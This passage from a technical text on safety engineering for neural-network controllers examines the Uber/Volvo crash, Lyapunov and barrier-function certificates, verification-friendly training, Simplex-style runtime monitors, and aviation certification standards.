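Even good evidence about each component doesn't show that the components work together. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Volvo's system switched off automatically whenever Uber's was driving.

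Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so both systems were likely to misinterpret the signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems tried to brake. In terms of contracts between components, Volvo's design assumed that nothing else in the car would use those frequencies or send automatic braking commands, and Uber's system violated both assumptions.

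Uber's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the car hit her at 39 mph. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path correctly, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 s before the impact. Uber's engineers had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and to leave such emergencies to the human operator. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds before the impact looking down at the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show.

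Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed track, the car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

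The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities. It also criticised the operator's distraction and Uber's inadequate safety culture, so the conflict between the two systems was only part of what went wrong. Both companies knew about the conflict, so secrecy doesn't explain it.

Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict between their systems within nine months. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, and resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system switched on. This required engineers from both companies to work together on the radars and the brakes. An integrator whose supplier refuses to cooperate may have no better option than to switch one system off, as Uber originally did.

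### Contracts, inspectors and proofs

An integrator can demand cooperation in the purchase contract. The supplier can easily share version numbers, advance notice of updates, a list of known problems and a full description of the interfaces, since these reveal almost nothing about how the network works. They let the integrator match operating hours to versions and spot conflicts like the one in Tempe. The weights and training data are the valuable part, and a large supplier can refuse to give them to a small customer.

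The supplier could instead state a Lipschitz constant, L, and accept liability if it is wrong. If the five-input cruise controller has no memory, L = 10 would make a proof practical. With a copy of the controller that runs in simulation at a million queries a second, the engineers could test all 3.1 × 10⁸ grid points in about five minutes. They would have to trust the supplier only on the value of L. For a controller that takes camera images, no grid is feasible even with a known L. Full disclosure wouldn't solve that problem, because verification tools can't yet handle a network of that size.

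An independent inspector could also examine the supplier's secrets under a confidentiality agreement and report only the verdict. Similarly, an aviation equipment supplier can already apply for its own FAA authorisation and show its records to the agency instead of the aircraft manufacturer.

This inspection works better for open-loop properties than for ruling out collisions, which would require the inspector to have both π, known to the supplier, and f, known to the integrator. The inspector also has to repeat the work for every update. The integrator remains responsible for the car's safety but has to rely on a verdict without seeing the reasons for it.

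The supplier could also ship a proof with each release. Computer scientists proposed this for ordinary programs in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. However, the basic form of proof-carrying code requires the integrator to have the program itself, which here includes the weights, to check the proof.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a supplier can use one to prove a property of its controller while keeping the weights secret. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves a statement such as "the output of the network behind this commitment never exceeds the limit for any input in this range", and the integrator checks the proof. The car also needs a way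 to confirm that it is running the committed network, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

The main drawback is that producing such a proof takes far more computing time than the calculation it covers. Most of these methods also use whole-number arithmetic, so the supplier would have to prove the property for a quantized network and install that same network in the car. The supplier still has to find a proof before hiding it, so cryptography won't help if α,β-CROWN can't decide whether the network has the property.

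To prove that the car won't collide, the supplier also needs the integrator's model of the brakes, tyres and sensors, which the integrator may be just as reluctant to share. If neither side can verify a large network, the integrator can only check each command during operation. Designs such as Black-Box Simplex do this without access to the controller's internals.

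## Training controllers so that they can be verified

If no tool can prove that a neural-network controller is safe, a company that trains its own controllers, unlike the buyer of a sealed unit, can train another one that is easier to verify. Manganaris and colleagues sort formal methods for learned robot controllers into those that guide training and those that check the result. Training for verification combines the two, because the engineer decides in advance what form the proof will take and trains the network to fit it.

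### Lyapunov functions

One such form of proof uses a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to each state, much as a swinging pendulum has a certain energy at each moment. Suppose that a system moves in steps, from x to g(x), and should settle at a target state x*. The conditions are:

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 in every other state,  V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the last condition holds in every state the system can enter, V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, so the system approaches its target.

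For the plant x⁺ = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, interval analysis gave a range of ±58 after ten steps. With V = x², the next value of V is 0.25x², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75. This calculation covers every starting state and all future time. It involves only one step, so errors can't build up from step to step as they do in reachability analysis.

Most controllers work only from some starting states. Consider an unstable plant whose command can't go beyond ±1:

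x⁺ = 1.5x + u,  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

From x = 1.9, the strongest correction brings the state to 1.85, and later steps can bring it to zero. From 2.1, the state rises to 2.15 despite the same correction, and it keeps growing after that. With a good controller, the states between −2 and 2 form the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system reaches its target.

If an engineer asks a tool to prove that V shrinks everywhere between −3 and 3, the tool will find a counterexample, even though the controller works well near zero. The tutorial by Li and colleagues on the verifier α,β-CROWN therefore uses a weaker condition. For every x in the box, the tool has to prove that

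V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box

The system then never leaves the region where V is below ρ. In the example, V = x² with ρ = 3.61 and κ = 0.05 certifies the states between −1.9 and 1.9, which is nearly the whole region of attraction.

In continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which V changes, so the tool also needs bounds on the slope of V. It must also check that the system can't leave the box.

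### Barrier functions

A car can settle at the right distance and still hit something on the way. To rule that out, engineers use a barrier function, h, which is negative in every unsafe state. The system has to start with h at or above zero and satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh whenever h ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

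Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall, and the controller directly sets its velocity u. If x is the distance to the wall, then ẋ = u. With h = x − 1 and α = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≥ −0.5(x − 1). The robot may approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 11 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 3 m away, and it must stop at 1 m. A controller that respects this limit in every state keeps the robot at least 1 m from the wall.

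A control barrier function meets a weaker condition, which is that in every state with h ≥ 0 at least one permitted command satisfies the inequality. The stopping-distance rule for the cruise control is an example that engineers can derive by hand. Ignoring the lag in the car's response, it corresponds to

h = g − v²/(2b) + w²/(2B)

with the gap g, the follower's speed v and braking b, and the lead car's w and B. If both cars brake as hard as they can, h stays constant. A safe command therefore always exists, but this doesn't prove that the installed controller will choose it.

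### Training a network to be the certificate

V and h are called certificates. When the plant is too complicated to derive one by hand, engineers can train a neural network to act as the certificate, often at the same time as the controller. A common method is counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train the networks on a sample of states.
2. Search for states that violate the inequality.
3. Add those states to the training data and train again.
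4. When the search finds no more violations, run a verifier over the whole region.

The verifier analyses one large function that contains the certificate, the controller and the plant's equations. The result doesn't depend on how the engineers found the certificate, so poor training can waste their time but can't cause the verifier to accept an invalid certificate.

Li, Zhong and colleagues found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) that this loop often fails without a good starting point, because counterexamples pile up faster than training removes them. They therefore added an earlier stage that estimates the region of attraction. It draws samples from inside and outside the current estimate and enlarges the training box to include the paths of simulated runs that reach the target. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region filled less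 than 1% of the training box, so almost all purely random samples would have fallen outside it and been of little use.

Their certified regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume grows quickly with width when a system has many state variables, so the larger figure can reflect a much smaller increase in width. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. Their extended version of α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas. This comparison covers only the systems they could formally verify, which had at most six state variables.

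The proofs also leave out a small area around the target, because the trained V isn't exactly zero there. They show that the system enters this area and stays in it, which is enough for most purposes.

Certified training uses the verifier during training. The tutorial describes dividing the region into boxes and using α,β-CROWN to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the safety margin in each one. Training then adjusts the weights to raise any bound that is below zero, and the algorithm splits boxes where this doesn't work. In effect, this method changes the network until even the verifier's loose bounds are enough to prove safety. For a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

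### How large the verified barrier functions are

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, trained networks first to tell safe states from unsafe ones and then to satisfy the barrier inequality. Their tool divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and splits any in which its bounds are too loose. They verified six networks on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card:

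| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The speed-up over dReal is more than 300-fold in both cases where dReal finished. But the four networks with two layers of 64 neurons took from 1.7 s to 36 minutes, so network size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. The difficulty also depends on the plant, and the benchmarks include several plants with two state variables and a pole on a cart, which has four.

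Vertovec and colleagues report that they certified 100% of the state space in all six cases. This means that the tool confirmed everywhere that the network h is a valid barrier function, not that the system is safe from every state. The barrier conditions impose no requirement at safe states where h is negative, so a network that was negative everywhere would also score 100% but would certify no starting states. An assessor therefore needs to know the size of the region where h is at least zero.

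These proofs don't cover a neural controller. Some of the plants have no control input, and for the others the proof shows only that a safe command exists.

### Set-based training

Engineers can also make a controller easier to verify without training a certificate. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that small input errors can change a network's output a lot. The usual remedy, adversarial training, looks for harmful errors one at a time and trains the network to withstand them. Set-based training instead takes all the errors up to a limit ε and passes them through the network together, as a zonotope. The result is a set that contains every command the network could give. Training then minimises a loss of the form

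½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d

where c is the centre of the output set, y is the desired output, d is the width of the set, and η sets how much the width matters. Wendl and colleagues use this loss for the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards during training, and they apply a similar width penalty to the controller.

Because the computed set is an over-approximation, penalising its width reduces both the network's real sensitivity and the error that the verifier adds. Controllers trained this way could be verified for input errors up to nine times larger than those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

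One of the ARCH competition's benchmarks tests the idea directly. A robot starts in a small square around the point (3, 3) and has to be near (0, 0) after 6 s. An obstacle between (1, 1) and (2, 2) blocks the straight path. The robot has four state variables, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons updates its commands every 0.2 s. The organisers provide two networks of this size, one trained conventionally and the other with sets. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

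| Tool | Conventional training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 32.6 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained network than on the conventional one, which it could prove safe only by repeatedly splitting the problem. CROWN-Reach divided the starting square into 640 boxes for the conventional network and 25 for the set-trained one.

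CORA's result probably overstates the benefit of set-based training, because three of CORA's developers also co-wrote the paper on set-based training, and both rely on zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, which comes from another group and bounds the network differently, was only six times faster with the set-trained network. Still, every tool tested on both networks did better on the set-trained one. The benchmark has only one pair of networks, so it can't establish how large the gain usually is.

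A robust controller isn't necessarily safe, since the width penalty doesn't account for obstacles. In the same competition, three tools refuted the requirement for a double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust", while two of them proved it for the "less robust" counterpart, which had wider limits. We know the set-trained robot is safe because the tools verified it, and the training only made that verification easier.

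### The price in performance

Making a controller less sensitive can make it worse at its job. Suppose that a controller applies u = −kx and that k = 1 gives the best performance. An input error of ±ε spreads the command over a width of 2kε. For states of typical size 1, the set-based loss is then, apart from a constant,

½(k − 1)² + (η/ε) ln k

If η/ε is 0.2, training that starts at k = 1 settles at k = 0.72, so the controller corrects errors 28% more weakly than it should. If η/ε is above 0.25, k falls to zero. The controller then ignores its input, so it is very easy to verify but useless. The engineer has to try several values of η. Wendl and colleagues report that their method improves the worst-case performance they can guarantee, so a customer may get a better guarantee but weaker performance under ordinary conditions.

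A more drastic solution is to replace the network with something simpler. In distillation, engineers run the trained network in many states, record its commands and fit a decision tree to them. Each path through the tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the gap is below 60 m, and ends in a fixed command. That command applies to a whole box of states, so a verification tool can read it directly from the tree instead of computing bounds on a network's output. VIPER, an algorithm published in 2018, produced trees that provably balance a pole on a cart and never lose a simplified version of the video game Pong. The proof covers only the tree, so the company has to install the tree instead of the original network.

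How much this reduces performance depends on the number of boxes. Suppose that the network's command changes by 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of closing speed. If each box covers 2 m/s, the tree's command can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s², and it jumps by 1 m/s² between neighbouring boxes, which passengers would feel. Halving the width of the boxes halves both figures. But if the controller has five inputs that all matter equally, halving the width along every input multiplies the number of boxes by 32. Trees therefore suit tasks with few inputs or in which the best command is the same over wide ranges of input values.

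Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran did for the collision-avoidance networks, has a similar effect but keeps the original network. On their coarsest grid, with steps of 500 feet, the network could receive a distance that was wrong by up to 250 feet. A finer grid reduces this error but gives the tool more cases to check.

### Where training for verification stops working

Every inequality for V or h contains the plant's equations, so a certificate is only as reliable as the plant model. In the unstable example, suppose a disturbance w shifts the state at each step. The region between −1.9 and 1.9 remains safe if w stays between −0.05 and 0.05. If w can reach ±0.1, the engineer can certify only the states between −1.8 and 1.8. The tutorial gives a general condition of this kind, which α,β-CROWN can check.

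The examples are also small. The largest barrier network in the table has about 66,000 parameters, and the robot-arm controller OpenVLA has roughly 100,000 times as many. Training for verification reduces the work needed to verify each region, but the number of regions can still multiply with each added state variable. The company must also repeat at least part of the verification whenever it retrains the controller.

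These training methods change the controller's weights, so they cannot help an integrator who buys a finished controller. A control barrier function can, because its inequality depends on the plant and the range of possible commands but not on the controller. The integrator can verify the function without the supplier's help and keep using it when the supplier changes the controller. The function shows which commands are safe in each state, but the car still needs a component that blocks the others while it is driving.

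## Guarding an unverified controller at run time

An integrator can place a runtime monitor between the controller and the plant to check every command and override any that would put safety at risk. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture from Sha and colleagues' 1995 report.

### How Simplex keeps a system safe

Simplex combines the high-performance controller with a monitor and a simpler, verified backup controller. Each control step works like this:

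1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts which states the plant could be in when the next command is due.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the monitor passes the command to the plant.
4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller takes over.

It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the next state is safe. A car that is 1 m from a wall and moving at 30 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable set, R, which contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it by two conditions. R contains no unsafe states, and the backup controller β never leaves it:

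if x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is in R

Here f gives the state one step later. If the system starts in R, it stays there, because the monitor accepts only commands that keep it in R, and the backup controller keeps it there after a rejection. The argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller chooses its commands, so it holds for a neural network, a supplier's black-box controller or even a controller that picks commands at random.

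The hard part is finding R, the backup controller's recoverable set. For a linear plant with linear limits, engineers can compute both the backup controller and R by solving a standard optimisation problem. For nonlinear plants there is no direct method, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). Early designs used an ellipse derived from a Lyapunov function. Zhong and colleagues describe this ellipse as usually very conservative, so the monitor overruled the new controller more often than necessary. Later designs enlarge the set with reachability analysis. Their backup controllers can keep the system safe from more states but may no longer be able to finish its task.

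### The switching distance for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. The monitor acts only every 0.1 s, however, and the worst command it could let through is an acceleration of 2 m/s². In 0.1 s, the car would then cover 3 m and reach 30.2 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller when the gap falls below

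30 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² + 30.2²/(2 × 6) ≈ 79 m

A monitor that accounts for the proposed command can intervene a little later. If the network is already braking at 3 m/s², the same calculation gives 76.5 m.

These distances depend on the assumed braking deceleration. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the last term rises from 76 to 114 m and the true threshold is about 117 m. A monitor programmed with 6 m/s² would still intervene only at 79 m, and the car could hit the obstacle at 17 m/s (63 km/h) even though the monitor had worked as designed. The engineers could program 4 m/s² instead, but on a dry road the monitor would then intervene 38 m earlier than necessary. They could also estimate the road's grip while driving, but this adds another component that has to be right. Any lag in the brakes' response would increase all these distances.

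### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex, the rejected controller stayed off until someone switched it back on. That is acceptable when testing new factory software, but a car would lose its better controller after the first mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for returning control and tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At the rover's full speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The difference between the two distances keeps the rover from switching controllers at every step.

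The monitor switched to the backup controller in 456 of 10,000 runs. Neural Simplex also uses these episodes to improve the network. While the backup controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands, and a simulation predicts where each one would have led. A training algorithm then updates the weights, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the system outside the recoverable set. After about 71,000 updates, Phan and colleagues tested the network without the guard from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Progress was uneven, as the network tested after 20,000 updates ran out of time in 49 runs, compared with 35 before retraining.

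Eight failures in 1,000 runs is a good result for training but useless as a safety claim, so the rover still needs its monitor.

Phan and colleagues also found that careless use of a guard can spoil training. In one experiment, the guard replaced each unrecoverable command from a pendulum controller, and the network learned only from the replacements. When tested, the resulting networks proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 runs, probably because they had never learned how bad those commands were. Networks that were penalized for their own unrecoverable commands proposed none.

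Phan and colleagues' other main example is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The backup controller can only switch off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once the patient has received it. They deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none, which by the 3/t rule supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000 simulated runs.

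### Checking a backup plan instead of a backup controller

Neural Simplex still needs a verified backup controller. Black-Box Simplex, designed by Mehmood and colleagues, replaces that controller with a plan that the monitor checks at every step. A planner, which may itself be a neural network, adds further commands after the neural controller's proposed command, intended to bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safely, such as a standstill, the monitor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the monitor continues with the last sequence that passed.

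For the car, the sequence could be the network's command for 0.1 s followed by full braking. At a gap of 80 m, even an acceleration of 2 m/s² passes the check, because the car would stop after 79 m. One step later, the gap is 77 m and the same acceleration fails. The car then follows the stored plan and stops 1 m short of the obstacle, even if the planner fails at every later step.

The design needs a safe plan at the start. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, argue that this should be much easier to provide than a controller that is safe when started from any state the network may reach. In their aircraft example, the first plan has every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

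Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation with deliberately poor controllers. In one run, 12 robots had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. The monitor rejected the proposed commands 10 times, and all the robots arrived. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

In the second test, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The planner used the early ACAS Xu networks, which Bak and Tran later found could lead to collisions. With three aircraft and no monitor, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which enforced a distance of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks were safe without the monitor but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. The monitor allowed them within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly much straighter paths.

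With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. A margin of half a foot is enough only because the simulated aircraft do exactly what the model predicts. If there are disturbances, the monitor has to compute a reachable set for each plan. This took about 2 ms for seven robots with linear equations and 28 state variables, but the F-16's equations are nonlinear, and 15 aircraft have 240 state variables.

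The method's main weakness is computing time. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. For 15 aircraft on a single processor, that falls to less than four times, so the monitor could check only about 7 s of flight in the 2 s between decisions. Faster code or more processors would help. If a check doesn't finish in time, the monitor uses the stored plan, so the aircraft remain safe. However, Sheikhi and colleagues warn that the design doesn't suit systems in which this happens often.

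### Keeping a budget of risk

If the disturbances have no firm limit, no plan is certain to be safe. The Safe-visor design of Zhong and colleagues therefore limits the probability of violating the requirement at any time during a mission to a chosen value, η. Before accepting a command, the monitor estimates

P(violation) = 1 − S_past × S_future

S_past is the probability that the system stayed safe through the steps so far, given the risks it took. S_future is the probability that it stays safe from now on if it carries out this command and the backup controller then takes over. The monitor accepts the command only if the result is at most η.

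Suppose that η is 1% and S_past is 0.996. The monitor accepts a command with an S_future of 0.995, which brings the total risk to 0.9%, but rejects one with 0.993, which brings it to 1.1%. It would accept both if the system had taken no risks earlier. Risky commands early in the mission therefore leave less room for risky ones later.

Engineers speed up this calculation by dividing the states into a finite grid and computing the backup controller's chances for every cell in advance. Even for the two-car example, which has only three state variables, Zhong and colleagues calculate that a full grid would need 149,000 gigabytes of memory. They reduced the model to one variable, which cut the memory needed to 1.6 megabytes, and included the error from this simplification in the guarantee.

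In the test with two cars, the controller picked commands at random. It met the requirement in 56% of runs without the guard. When the guard was added, the monitor accepted 27% of the controller's commands. In a second example, a trained network controlled the speed of an electric motor for seven minutes at a time. Alone, the network violated the requirement in every run. With Safe-visor and η set to 0.1%, it had no violations in 100,000 simulated runs, and the monitor accepted 85% of its commands. Each check took about 0.4 ms, well within the 20 ms between motor commands.

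### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

The monitor doesn't have to choose between two controllers. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the proposed command as little as possible, just enough to satisfy the barrier inequality. For the car and the stationary obstacle, with a gap g and a speed v, the engineers can use h = g − v²/12. With α = 1 per second, the inequality ḣ ≥ −αh limits the acceleration a to

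a ≤ 6(h/v − 1)

At 30 m/s and a gap of 105 m, the filter allows no further acceleration. It requires braking at 3 m/s² at 90 m and at 5.2 m/s² at 79 m. Simplex would leave the network in control until 79 m and then brake at 6 m/s². The filter is more comfortable for passengers, but it intervenes sooner. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt.

The filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Mehmood and colleagues point out that this problem may have no solution, or that the computer may fail to find a good one in time. Engineers can rule out the first possibility by proving that, in every state the filter allows, at least one permitted command satisfies the inequality.

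The designs differ mainly in what the integrator has to provide:

| Design | What it still requires |
|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup controller and its recoverable set |
| Neural Simplex | The same, plus the network's weights for retraining |
| Black-Box Simplex | One safe plan at the start, and checks that usually finish in time |
| Safe-visor | Probabilities for the disturbances, and a grid of states small enough to store |
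| Barrier-function filter | A verified control barrier function, and a solution to the optimisation problem at every step |

All of them also need a model of the plant and a reliable measurement of its state.

### Keeping the network's software away from the monitor

A monitor is no use if the network's software can crash it or slow it down. Nesti and colleagues address this by running two separate virtual machines on one chip. One runs the network under Linux. The other runs the monitor, the backup controller and the software for the sensors and motors, under an operating system with predictable timing. A hypervisor, a small program beneath both, controls which memory and devices each can use. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor can switch to the backup controller.

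Nesti and colleagues built this design for two machines. The first is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. Its equations are simple enough for a Lyapunov function to give the region from which the backup controller can recover. The second is a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They note that it can be difficult to write equations that cover every hazard for such a machine, so the rover's monitor uses a safety envelope, which can limit its speed and its distance from nearby obstacles. They report that the backup controller prevented faults caused by the network in both machines.

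The safety case for the pendulum is stronger than the one for the rover. A limit on speed and distance is sensible for a slow rover that can stop almost anywhere, but it is weaker than a proof that the backup controller can recover from every state inside the limit. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each works well alone, and that engineers have to allow for communication delays between the two virtual machines.

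### Runtime assurance on real aircraft

The US Air Force began fielding a guard of this kind on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects against mistakes by the pilot, who is the unverified controller here. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

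The calculation resembles the one for the car. Pulling up at 5 g leaves about 4 g to curve the flight path upwards, because gravity cancels the rest. An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s then follows a circle of about 1,600 m radius and loses about 470 m of height before it levels out. Rolling upright loses more height. The designers' aims were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot and to avoid collisions. Pilots would be tempted to turn off a system that interrupted low-level flying without good reason.

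The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots, which is good evidence that a monitor and an automatic backup can work in service, but much weaker evidence that they can keep an unverified controller safe. Trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, so a system that prevented nine out of ten such crashes would be a great success. A neural network that issued dangerous commands every hour would need a far more reliable guard.

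In 2023, machine-learning software also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over. That is reasonable for a test programme, but an unmanned aircraft doesn't have this human backup.

ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance of unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions Using Run-Time Assurance*, covers aircraft systems more generally. It describes an architecture much like Simplex, in which a safety monitor and a switch surround a "complex function", such as a neural network, and one or more recovery functions can take over from it. The developer concentrates the safety evidence on the parts around the complex function. The standard gives applicants and authorities a common vocabulary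 for such designs, but it doesn't establish whether a particular recovery function works on a particular aircraft.

### What the integrator still has to certify

Guarding a network at run time means the integrator no longer has to prove anything about the network's commands. But in an aircraft where a dangerous command could cause a crash, the guard alone then has to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The certification work therefore moves to the monitor, the backup controller, the sensors and the plant model. The main advantage of this approach is that these are usually easier to verify than a large network.

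The sensors may be the hardest part. If the distance sensor overestimates the distance by 5 m, the monitor switches 5 m too late, and the car can hit the obstacle at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). If the sensor misses the obstacle entirely, the monitor does not intervene. If the monitor gets its distances from the same camera and image-recognition network as the controller, both will miss the same obstacles, and the safety argument again depends on an unverified network. Research on guards often avoids this problem. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the system, and when Zhong and colleagues tested Safe-visor on a real drone, they measured its position and speed with a motion-capture system, which a delivery drone does not have outdoors.

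The integrator also needs evidence that the monitor runs on time. If the monitor in the car misses one check, the worst command can act for 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, and the safe switching distance rises from 79 to 83 m. An integrator who can't rule out a missed check has to use the larger distance.

The guarantee also applies only if the system starts in a recoverable state and nothing outside the model, such as a driver who cuts in, pushes it out. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 79 m to stop, so if its sensor detects obstacles only within 60 m, the monitor would have to limit the speed to 26 m/s. A car can use a standstill as its safe state, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its backup controller may have to work for hours.

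A guard also doesn't protect against hazards missing from its requirement. A monitor that prevents the car from hitting obstacles ahead would let a network stop in the fast lane of a motorway, where another car could hit it from behind. The integrator has to find such hazards in advance and either add checks for them to the monitor or show that the network doesn't cause them.

Finally, a monitored system still has to do its job. A monitor that rejected every command would satisfy Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem, provided that the first plan was safe. In the drone test by Zhong and colleagues, a trained network had to keep the drone within 0.5 m of a moving ground vehicle in each horizontal direction. On its own, the network let the drone drift too far away. With Safe-visor, the drone stayed within the limits, but the monitor accepted only 2.5% of the network's commands in one direction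 and 8% in the other, so the backup controller was in charge more than 90% of the time. In simulation, the monitor had accepted 70% of the commands from a controller that chose them randomly, although the two tests differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. Zhong and colleagues explain that the network performed worse on the real drone because the model used in training didn't match the drone. An integrator with results like these would get little of the performance that had justified using a network.

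## What aviation, road and machinery rules now accept

An integrator who has added safeguards around a network, or proved some of its properties, still has to convince an authority that the evidence is sufficient. Aviation authorities have begun to accept neural networks for functions with minor effects, but not for flight control. Road rules focus on how the vehicle behaves and set few requirements for how developers build its controller. In factories and process plants, engineers usually keep neural networks out of the safety functions.

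### Aviation's unfinished standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards used in aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. In April 2021 it published a statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988 / EUROCAE ER-022). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development methods alone don't give enough confidence in learned systems. Its concerns included the lack of traceability, whether the training data are sufficient, and how a component with statistical performance fits into a system with fixed requirements.

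In response, the committee is writing a new standard, ED-324 (also called ARP6983). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from August 2025, gave a target date of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

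The draft treats a network and the data processing around it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. Developers write requirements for this unit, manage its data, and train and verify the network. They then follow existing software and hardware standards to install it. They must also show that the installed network performs as well as the trained one, because quantization or a different processor can change its outputs.

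The first version will exclude most neural controllers. It goes no higher than Level C, while a flight controller whose faults can be catastrophic needs Level A. It also covers only frozen networks trained by supervised learning, according to the glossary of the trade publication The Air Current. A frozen network no longer learns in service, and in supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer.

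Controllers often have no labelled correct answers to learn from. A person can mark the runway in a photograph, but nobody can label the best motor command for a racing drone mid-turn. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the controller's behaviour determines which data it is trained on, so they can't check the data for completeness before training starts. For example, a cruise control that learns early on to stay 100 m behind the next car will collect little data on 60 m gaps.

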